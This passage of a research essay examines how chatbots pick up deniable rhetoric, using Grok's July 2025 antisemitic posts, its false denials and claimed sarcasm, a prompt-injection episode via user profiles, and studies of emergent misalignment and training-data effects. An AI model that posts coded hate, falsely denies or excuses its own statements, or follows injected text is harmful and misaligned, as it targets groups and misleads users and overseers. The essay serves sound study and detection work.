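| "MechaHitler" was "pure satire" | Michigan Public | Grok used the name but didn't mean it | Ironic distancing |
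| "I didn't make any antisemitic comments yesterday or ever" | CNBC | Nothing | Denial |
| It couldn't "confirm or deny" having praised Hitler | CNBC | Nothing | Refusing to answer, perhaps honestly |

The claim of sarcasm is weak. Under both the echo and pretence theories, a sarcastic speaker must show some contempt for the view being voiced, and "Yeah, I said it" shows the opposite. Grok also wrote that it had deleted the post, but CBS News reports that the team behind Grok deleted it. In another post, Grok wrote that Musk had "built me this way from the start."

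The last two statements in the table contradict each other. Grok denied ever writing an antisemitic post, but it also told CNBC that it had no direct access to its post history, which would leave it no basis for the denial. If it did lack access, the denial need not have been a tactic, since a model with no record of its posts may describe how it is supposed to behave instead.

Missing records explain the Cindy Steinberg case less well. According to CBS News, Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified her, then went on referring to her and making antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. This is the episode's closest match to Dan's retraction and restatement, except that Dan waits until the newcomer has gone before restating. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston as saying that in one of the most widely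 shared threads, Grok kept going while several users objected. A model that had lost track of its correction, or was following the earlier posts in the thread, would also continue in front of users who objected.

### xAI's explanation

xAI published an apology and an explanation on July 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds into the X version of Grok had brought back some old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. on July 8, or 6 p.m. on the East Coast. Czopek's timeline has Grok disowning the Hitler post at around 6 p.m. Eastern.

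xAI said it had found the harmful instructions through experiments, including ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its values and reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model."

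On the same day, Musk blamed the model for a tendency that his company had just attributed to a few lines of instructions. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said that hours of work on the system prompt hadn't solved the problem, because "too much garbage" was reaching Grok through the underlying model. He may have been talking about Grok 4, which xAI had released three days earlier, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other.

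Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council also challenged xAI's account, pointing out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and, as Axios reports it, that this wasn't new. If many of those posts were antisemitic and came before July 7, xAI's account would be seriously incomplete, but Axios gives no dates for them. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. At that rate, it could have produced 1,600 such posts in the 16 hours that xAI described, so hundreds of posts would be consistent with xAI's account. "Every damn time" is also an ordinary phrase, so some of the posts may not have been antisemitic. Reichlin-Melnick himself blamed "the prompts Musk put in a few days ago" for turning Grok into "an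 antisemitism machine."

The post about Hollywood is better evidence against xAI because Grok wrote it on July 5, two days before the faulty update. It was a response to a leading question and milder than the later posts, but it shows that Grok would already repeat an antisemitic trope while attributing it to unnamed critics.

### Training, instructions, posts and baiting

The strongest evidence points to Grok's instructions as the cause, since the worst posts appeared soon after the update and xAI reported tests that pointed to particular lines. Apart from the old instructions, xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt over the holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which updates that July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok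 still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

thezvi doubted that the published line could be enough by itself, and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no such effect. xAI removed the line on July 8, but according to The Decoder, Grok 4's prompt again allowed politically incorrect statements. xAI evidently didn't think that this permission alone had caused the trouble. None of the instructions it did blame mentions Jews or surnames, either. They could make Grok blunter or more inclined to copy a thread, but it must have got the meme from somewhere else.

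Grok could have picked this up from posts it read while answering. The troll account had written that white children were "just future fascists", and Grok's reply used the words "future fascists", so that post clearly influenced the reply. But the account's message, as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), doesn't mention surnames. Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified" because nobody had posted anything bigoted in the widely shared thread before Grok did. This is a good objection to the idea that Grok was merely echoing that thread, but a weaker one to the idea that it was echoing posts in general, because Grok can also search X for material outside the thread.

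Grok copied users' tone at other times too. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these and found that in most cases, either a user had told Grok to play a character or Grok had matched a user's slang and swearing.

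The classifier found no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes July 8, but this is weak evidence about what Grok posted. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, so their figure is a lower bound. A classifier trained on open abuse might also have missed the phrase "every damn time". Both problems would affect any attempt to use posts that are still online to estimate how often a public chatbot uses coded language.

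Musk first attributed the posts to baiting, writing on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated." Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and the question under Torba's post assumed there was a "problem" to deal with. thezvi suggests that "MechaHitler" started with a user who offered Grok a choice of two offensive names, though Grok embraced the one it picked.

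Baiting explains the answer about Hitler much better than it explains the remark about the surname, since "who is this lady?" isn't a leading question. thezvi points out, though, that a message to Grok can contain instructions that are invisible in a screenshot. People also shared the most shocking replies and ignored the ordinary ones.

The remaining possibility is that Grok learned the meme in training. The Wall Street Journal's account, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, says that Musk wanted to use X's posts and comments to help train Grok, and an expert told Czopek that xAI had done so in part. Grok could have learned the meme from people who used it on X, or equally well from articles that explain it to outsiders, which may be how GPT-3 learned politicians' codes. The members of Congress asked xAI what it does to keep antisemitic material out of its training data. An answer would help, but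 it wouldn't show which documents Grok learned the meme from.

The best available comparison is between Grok on X and the private version, which thezvi noted was behaving normally by all reports. If both used the same model, its training alone can't have caused the outburst on X, and the instructions or the posts must have contributed. But Futurism reports that a former insider told The Information that the version on X seemed to lack some controls that developers usually add after pretraining. If so, the two versions also differed in their post-training.

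The public record therefore supports a combination of causes but doesn't show how much each contributed. Grok had access to the meme, from its training or from posts, and something on or just before July 8 made it much more likely to use it. Separating the causes would require asking the same model "who is this lady?" with and without the old instructions, then with and without access to X's posts. xAI could do this, and says it ran something like the first comparison, but outsiders don't have that version of the model or a full record of the text it processed.

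### Earlier and later incidents

The cause of an episode in May 2025 is clearer. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Neither baiting nor the surrounding posts can explain why Grok raised the subject when asked about a pitcher's pay. In that reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and wrote that "some argue" it was true, before mentioning that South African courts had rejected it. An instruction can evidently produce weasel words on a subject that nobody in the conversation has raised.

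In the same month, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." It added that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable. This works as a figleaf, since a defender could quote it to argue that Grok hadn't denied the Holocaust. xAI blamed these statements on an unauthorised modification too.

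Microsoft's Tay is the usual precedent for users baiting a chatbot. Twitter users got it to praise Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Tay's statements were open rather than coded; for example, The Intercept (2025) quotes it as calling the Holocaust "made up".

"MechaHitler" came back within days of the apology, after Grok had posted that the name was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated." According to xAI's July 15 explanation, reported by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up the viral MechaHitler meme. The chatbot returned to a name it had disowned because of these search results, not because of a plan, and the results came from publicity about the first outburst. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

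A month later, Grok made the opposite mistake when a user asked it to analyse a photograph of a cloudy sky captioned "everywhere you go, they follow". It replied that the post "appears to be a dog whistle invoking anti-Semitic tropes." Futurism, which reported the exchange, calls the photograph seemingly innocuous.

In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat false criminal accusations against Musk by writing them into their own X profiles, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). When people asked Grok to explain, it said there was no evidence for the central accusation and attributed its posts to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads acts as an instruction. This explanation was better than the ones it gave in 2025 because anyone could check the profiles. The report describes Grok withdrawing the accusation and does not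 mention Grok making it again.

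## What a model takes from a community's text

To predict the posts on Dan's forum, a model has to learn how the regulars write. It also has to recognise when a text comes from them, because the same half-sentence about parking will probably end differently in a council report.

### Guessing who is writing

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a simplified body of text that has only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. To find the chance of a word, take each source in turn, multiply the chance that the text so far comes from it by the rate at which that source would continue with the word, and add up the results:

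*p*(word | context) = Σ *p*(source | context) × *p*(word | context, source).

The same sum works for phrases and for any number of communities. Suppose "thank the tourists" appears in 5% of parking complaints on Dan's forum and in 0.01% of parking complaints elsewhere. If, given the context, there is a 1% chance that the forum is the source, the phrase has a probability of 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. If that chance is 60%, the probability is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.01%, or about 3%. The change in context makes the phrase about 50 times as likely without the model learning anything new.

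It doesn't take much context to do this. If a text contains two sentences that are each 12 times as common on the forum as elsewhere, and the two are independent clues, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the text comes from the forum would rise from 1% to about 59%. Castillo and colleagues warn that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode". If a model happens to write the phrase itself in a neutral context, the chance that the text comes from the forum rises to about 83%, and a second use becomes about 70 times as likely as the first was.

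A model could therefore be able to reproduce the forum's style exactly and almost never use it in ordinary conversation. The style would appear unprompted only if something made the model treat an ordinary question as forum text, or if the phrase became more common in its other writing. But the formula describes an ideal predictor. Real communities overlap, and a real model may not represent each one separately.

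### Adding 4chan to the training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how a hostile forum's text affects a model. They trained a series of small models from scratch, each with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text. To this text they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and they trained each mixture twice.

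The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
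|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxic text as the model writes. The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then left that model less toxic than the one trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents abuse more distinctly, which gives the treatments a clearer target. In support of this, simple classifiers could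 detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model with the most 4chan text. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

These scores measure open abuse. Perspective API gave Mendelsohn's dog-whistle sentences lower scores than the same sentences with slurs, so the treatment would appear to have worked even if the model had only swapped its slurs for coded terms. 4chan users have such terms, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether their models used them.

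### Vocabulary

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to test for. *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) hides a slang word in a sentence and has a model trained on Reddit communities fill the gap. A model could pass such a test by correctly filling in a slang word such as "tourists" without having learned when members of the community claim to be joking.

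Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, examined vocabulary, topics, sentiment and fluency. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) related to city life. They trained a small IBM model to write replies for the ten largest communities, with the community's name in the system prompt. A classifier scored 0.262, or 2.6 times chance, at identifying which of the ten communities a reply was written for. Part of even this modest score may reflect subject matter, because the model was answering real posts from each community.

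Most of what the model picked up seems to have come from Reddit in general. The gap in sentiment between its replies and real ones was 0.302 before training. It fell to 0.090 after training on text pooled from all the communities, and to 0.067 when that text was labelled by subreddit. Vocabulary overlap rose from 0.192 to 0.212 with pooled text, and only to 0.216 with the labels. A chatbot that sounds like a forum regular may have learned from forums in general rather than from any particular one.

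### Opinions and stereotypes

Training can change a model's opinions even when the text contains none of a community's vocabulary. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers favoured free markets but were written in dry academic prose and avoided parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary. After training, the model's answers moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction as training did, but not as far.

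Some of the more alarming results may reflect a model's greater readiness to go along with extreme questions from either side, rather than its ideology. Graham and colleagues also gave the models leading questions designed to draw out extreme views, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The right-leaning economics answers raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left questions.

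The direction of a change can also be hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models' political beliefs changed substantially, but mostly in similar ways and with no clear leaning.

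One explanation for such side effects is that narrow training brings out a character the model has already learned. The best-known case is "emergent misalignment", described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to an account in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code fits a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training moves the model towards such characters. As evidence for this, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appears on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern makes the misbehaviour more common, and weakening it makes the misbehaviour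 less common.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the idea more directly. Blocking a small set of internal patterns throughout the narrow training reduced the broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding the same patterns to a model without that training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that training reaches a broad change of this kind more easily than a narrow one.

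If this account is right, training a chatbot on a few hundred blunt replies could give it the whole persona of a forum regular, including habits absent from those replies, such as using coded words. But the sarcastic troublemaker is a stock character in novels and films as well as on forums, so this account doesn't trace the persona to any one community.

Stereotypes are just as hard to trace. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* (2026) describes an experiment by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote short biographies for 252 names, half of them Jewish. After the researchers removed signs of religion, AI systems rated the characters with Jewish names as more competent and dominant but less warm and less likable. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral gave similar results. This stereotype is centuries old, so a model could have learned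 it from almost anywhere.

Two other studies examine how training text affects a model's general outlook, though neither tests for deniable tactics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies the political leaning of documents used to train three families of models and compares it with the stances the models take. This comparison can reveal a match, but it can't show that the text caused the stance because the study doesn't change the text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) changes the text by continuing a model's pretraining on junk posts from Twitter/X. It reports lasting damage to the model's reasoning and, under one definition of junk, "dark" personality traits.

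### Conversational tactics

Tone is the nearest thing to a tactic that anyone has measured across many communities. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two Gemini models write reactions to news stories about COVID-19, with or without the name of the subreddit they were writing for. They used GPT-5 to label the tone of these reactions and of 9,947 real comments from 207 subreddits, then compared the two sets. The labels describe what a commenter is doing, so they can separate sarcastic agreement from sincere agreement.

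Naming the subreddit brought the models' overall mix of tones closer to the real one, as the formula predicts, because the name identifies which community's habits to use. It helped much less with reactions to particular stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reactions matched the community's attitude 59% of the time without the name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 63% to 62%. The models roughly reproduced how sarcastic a community was in general, but not what it would be sarcastic about. Similarly, someone who knew only that Dan jokes a lot couldn't predict that he would say he was joking when the newcomer pressed him.

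Training on a community's own text may help where a prompt doesn't. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict which comments 15 Reddit communities valued. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best prompted model scored 0.62 and the best trained classifier 0.74. This tested only recognition, so it doesn't show that the trained systems would write the way the community likes.

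Studies that trained models to write like a community have measured things other than deniable or ambiguous rhetoric. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) trained a separate Llama-3 model for each of several communities concerned with eating disorders, and scored the models' posts on authenticity, emotional tone, toxicity and harm. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama-2 model on comments from 16 mostly political subreddits. Sixteen people then rated replies to ten comments. They found the trained model, when it was also given a prompt, slightly more credible than real commenters (3.87 against 3.71 out of 5). But the most provocative replies came from the model without the Reddit training, given the same prompt, which asked for something engaging and thought-provoking. Both results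 are weak evidence, because there were so few raters and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of its training settings.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used more obviously argumentative text from the subreddit Change My View, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They selected 24,000 replies that were toxic and persuasive and trained Qwen-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to write replies like them. They measured harassment with an automatic moderation tool and had Claude score persuasiveness. The persuasiveness score doesn't distinguish replies that persuade with a good statistic from those that use a misleading one or a nasty hint.

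One of Graham and colleagues' datasets comes closest to training a model on a deniable tactic. It consists of 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim has research behind it, but the writer chose the claims to sell the product, which is paltering if it leaves the customer with a false impression. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1's score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

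The selective truth may not have caused the effect, because a second dataset, which gave accurate food safety advice in the voice of a glossy wellness magazine, had almost the same effect (0.58). Graham and colleagues also didn't check whether the model had started to palter about other things. They could have asked it to sell the used car with the misfiring engine from Liang and colleagues' test.

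These studies show that a model's vocabulary, tone and opinions can change when it trains on new text. None of them counted insinuations, retractions followed by restatements, or claims to have been joking, and they leave open whether a model can carry a tactic over to a new subject.

### What post-training hides and what it removes

In terms of the formula, post-training can reduce a habit either by making the model less likely to treat a conversation as forum text or by making the phrase rarer even in forum text. A model changed only in the first way will return to the habit when something in the conversation looks like the forum.

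Dubiński and colleagues found this sort of behaviour when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. In another version, a fifth of the training text consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

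Training on good answers afterwards worked better. When the researchers followed the insecure code with 10,000 helpful answers, the rate fell to nearly zero on standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The later training evidently removed most of the behavior, and what remained depended on the context.

Wichers and colleagues tried to stop their model from learning the abuse. They added an instruction to every training example, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", and left it out when they tested the model. Four of the five instructions reduced harassment more than the usual alternative of training normally and asking for polite replies afterwards. This is probably because the instruction accounts for the abuse, so the model's behaviour without it doesn't have to change much. The developer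 has to know about the unwanted habit beforehand to use this method, which is a problem if the habit is a code that nobody at the company can read.

This method can also leave a model with a habit that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seldom misbehaved without a system prompt, but it did under innocent ones, such as a prompt asking it to be truth-seeking, and especially under one that closely resembled the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's outburst. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. An instruction that is harmless for one model can therefore bring out misbehavior that another learned in training.

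Differences from pretraining can also survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their text about AI, then gave them written scenarios with a good and a bad option. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out, 51% for the one trained with added invented documents about AI behaving badly, and 9% for the one trained with added documents about AI behaving well. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about AI behaving well.

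More surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained with the bad examples chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This resembles Li and colleagues' result, in which direct preference optimisation worked best on models that had trained on some 4chan text. Including more of a forum's text in pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily give the finished chatbot more of the forum's habits.

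A difference between models can also be hidden after one stage of training and appear after the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the copies performed almost identically. Direct preference optimisation then made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on ordinary web text, compared with 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on text about safety.

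These experiments concern abuse, bad advice and refusals, which are easier to spot than hints. Raters who mark down slurs may miss a coded word, so post-training could well suppress a forum's open hostility and leave its deniable hostility in place. Post-training can also introduce vague wording, as Liang and colleagues found.

### An experiment that would answer the question

To learn whether a model takes tactics from a community, researchers would have to train several models the same way, changing only that community's text. Leaving the community's forum out of one model's training text wouldn't be enough, because the model trained with the forum would also have trained on more informal writing, more complaints and more hostile opinions, any of which could explain a difference between the two. The table shows four versions of the training text that would separate these influences.

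| Text added to the same base | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Posts from an ordinary forum on the same subjects | Informal writing about those subjects |
| News articles that explain the hostile forum's codes | What the codes mean, as outsiders describe them |
| The hostile forum's posts, rewritten to say everything openly | The forum's opinions, without its tactics |
| The hostile forum's original posts | Its opinions and its tactics |

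The most important comparison is between the last two rows. If the model trained on the original posts used more hints and fake retractions than the model trained on the open versions, the forum's opinions couldn't explain the difference. The rewriting itself might have an effect, so a further version should paraphrase the posts but keep the tactics.

The researchers would first have to remove the forum from the base text, and a crude filter would also remove a lot of other text. Tice and colleagues' filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining text. De Kock and colleagues mention that removing toxic text also affects how models represent other groups, including queer communities. It would be safer to remove the forum's own pages and search for quotations from them elsewhere. The researchers could also plant an invented code word in the posts, so that a model could learn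 it only from the forum.

Cost limits the size of the models. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip, and they could afford only one run per version, so some of their smaller differences may be chance. Li and colleagues' models needed fewer than 200 chip-hours each, but models that small may be unable to keep up a conversation long enough to retract a claim and bring it back. As a compromise, researchers could follow Lu and colleagues and add the text to copies of one partly trained model, with at least three runs per version. Tice and colleagues found that text added late had a larger effect on their models before post-training. Adding a forum's posts late could therefore exaggerate the effect they would have if scattered throughout pretraining, so researchers should confirm any positive result with a full run.

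All the models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would test them before and after each stage. The test conversations shouldn't resemble the forum's or cover its favourite subjects, since a model could otherwise pass by repeating familiar phrases. Suitable tests might look like these.

| Tactic | Conversation | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle | A user asks for tips on visiting a museum | The planted code word, used in its hidden sense |
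| Insinuation | A user asks for a reference for a colleague | A hint at a fault that the model disowns when asked about it |
| Paltering | A user asks for help describing a bicycle to a buyer | True statements that conceal a fault the model knows about |
| Retraction and restatement | Two users disagree with the model about a recipe | A withdrawn claim that returns after the objector leaves, with no new evidence |
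| Ironic distancing | A user objects to a remark about a film | A claim to have been joking when nothing marked the remark as a joke |

The researchers would need a great many conversations. With the figures from Dan's forum, a model that gives the forum a weight of 1% would use the phrase in about six of 10,000 suitable answers, and a model that had never trained on the forum would use it in about one. That difference could easily be chance. In 100,000 answers, the counts would be about 60 and 10, a difference too large to be chance.

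The researchers should also repeat the tests with cues that make the conversation look progressively more like the forum, from its spelling to a whole thread. If the habit appears only with strong cues, the model has learned how the forum writes but uses that knowledge only in forum-like text. If it appears in the conversation about the recipe, and more often than in the model trained on the open versions, the model has learned the tactic itself from the community. If every model starts to use vague wording after the same reward training, including the one trained on the ordinary forum, the rewards are the better explanation. To find out whether any model uses a tactic strategically, the researchers would still have to vary the audience.

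Li and colleagues' models would make a first attempt easy, because they already differ only in how much 4chan text they trained on. The team measured the models' toxicity and general ability, and tested how easily adversarial prompts could get harmful answers out of some of them, but didn't look for deniable tactics. Testing for 4chan's code words would show whether the models had learned them, and whether direct preference optimisation reduced their use as much as it reduced open abuse.

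## How evaluators could detect deniable rhetoric

Matched training runs can show where a tactic comes from only if researchers can count how often each model uses it. The best-developed methods for this look for coded words, and researchers built them for human-written text.

### Finding coded words in human text

Evaluators can easily search for known codes, but most of these terms also have ordinary uses. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a bean but can also mock liberal men as effeminate. For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues searched Reddit comments and speeches in Congress for the terms in Mendelsohn's glossary. They got about 7 million matches, but the search could not separate coded uses from ordinary ones.

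They first asked four language models open questions about 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. For each sentence, the models had to say whether it contained a dog whistle, which words were the dog whistle and what they meant. Gemini did best when the prompt included a few examples, getting 86.7% of its answers right on the first question, 75.5% on the second and 73.5% on the third. Online workers got 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%, even though they could pick the words and meanings from a list.

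Kruk and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that never changed. In a test on 124 labelled sentences, up to 96.2% of those GPT-4 marked as coded were correct, but requiring consistent answers also made it miss more of the coded sentences. They then ran the method on 100,000 of their matches and kept 16,550 examples.

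Of 400 examples checked by hand, only 85.3% were right. Some of the errors were terms used with a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as anti-Muslim, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting those as correct raises the figure to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims abroad feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam.

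This method needs a list of known codes. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether software can extend such a list. A system gets a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known codes, and has to find the others. Their own system, EarShot, converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the posts closest to those containing the known codes. In one version, a language model then lists any codes it finds in these posts. In the other, a filter discards posts that don't look hateful or coded, and a second program picks out keywords from the rest.

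| Collection and version | Suggestions that were right | Hidden codes found |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, language model lists codes | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Twitter, language model lists codes | 0.9% | 60.3% |
| Twitter, filter and keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% |

On Twitter, someone checking the language model's list would read about 106 suggestions for every real code. The keyword version produced a cleaner list, but its 1.5% apparently represents two codes out of 136. Sasse and colleagues conclude that none of these results are good enough for real use. Finding codes was also easier in their Twitter collection than on the real site, because they built the collection so that one tweet in seven contained a known code.

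However, the scoring counted a suggestion as correct only if it appeared in the glossary, so a system that discovered an unlisted code would have lost marks. The language models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably produce better lists.

A third approach describes how codes work instead of listing them. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort coded language into 11 classes according to how a reader recovers the meaning. One class covers formal encodings such as "161", which stands for AFA (Anti-Fascist Action) because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet. When the researchers added descriptions of the classes to the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky rose from 78.5% to 84.3%. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three for DeepSeek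 V4.

The descriptions also caused more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words, the descriptions raised the share it found from 48.3% to 62.3%, but lowered the share of its marks that were correct from 79.1% to 70.7%. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested models on Chinese online reviews, found a similar trade-off between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of correct flags.

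With the descriptions, GPT-5.4 recognised 95.2% of the posts that contained a formal encoding. It recognised only 71.1% of posts where a familiar expression had taken on a new meaning, the lowest figure for any class. Dan's "tourists" belongs to that class. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that knowing how a writer hid a meaning doesn't reveal why they hid it, or whether the message is harmful.

### When the writer is a model

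Knowing who Dan is helps readers work out what he means, because he posts on a forum where the regulars share a code. De Kock and colleagues asked their specialists whether a word suggests that its writer belongs to the group. That question doesn't fit a chatbot, which answers everybody and belongs to no forum. It would be better to ask whether members would think the text was meant for them.

Chatbots also explain codes much more often than forum regulars do. If a user asks what "cosmopolitan" can mean, a good answer includes the antisemitic sense, and a method like that of Kruk and colleagues could easily mistake the explanation for a coded use. A judge should therefore have separate labels for using a code and discussing one. EarShot's filter is also a poor fit for chatbots because it keeps only text that looks hateful. Post-training makes openly hateful text rare, so the filter could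 discard the answers an evaluator wants to find.

On the other hand, an evaluator can ask a model the same thing thousands of times and change one detail each time, such as the audience. That isn't possible with a human writer like Dan. Repetition could also help evaluators find unknown codes without a glossary, though this seems to be untested. An evaluator could put the same questions to two models, one trained on the forum's original posts and the other on the openly worded versions. Words that the first model uses much more often would be candidate codes, which people could then check in context.

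### Looking for vagueness and other covert influence

*Unknown Unknowns* tests detection on model-written text. It describes ten kinds of "hidden intention", which are patterns in a model's answers that could steer users without their noticing. The first is strategic vagueness, which covers weasel words, equivocation and excessive hedging. The others are false authority, needless refusals, invented consensus, unsafe code, covert advertising, political slant, flattering a user's existing beliefs, emotional pressure and disinformation.

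The researchers first looked for each kind in three public models, using five prompts per category, and found at least one example from every model. Their example of strategic vagueness comes from Qwen 4B. Asked whether capital punishment deters crime, it replied that some studies had found an effect and others hadn't. The research on deterrence is disputed, so this could just as well be an honest hedge.

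To measure how well detectors work, researchers needed answers that they already knew contained or lacked the behaviour being detected. They set up two small models to show each behaviour on one topic and answer normally on others. For strategic vagueness, one version of the model was evasive about AI and another was evasive about exercise. This gave them 400 answers per category, about half of which contained the behaviour.

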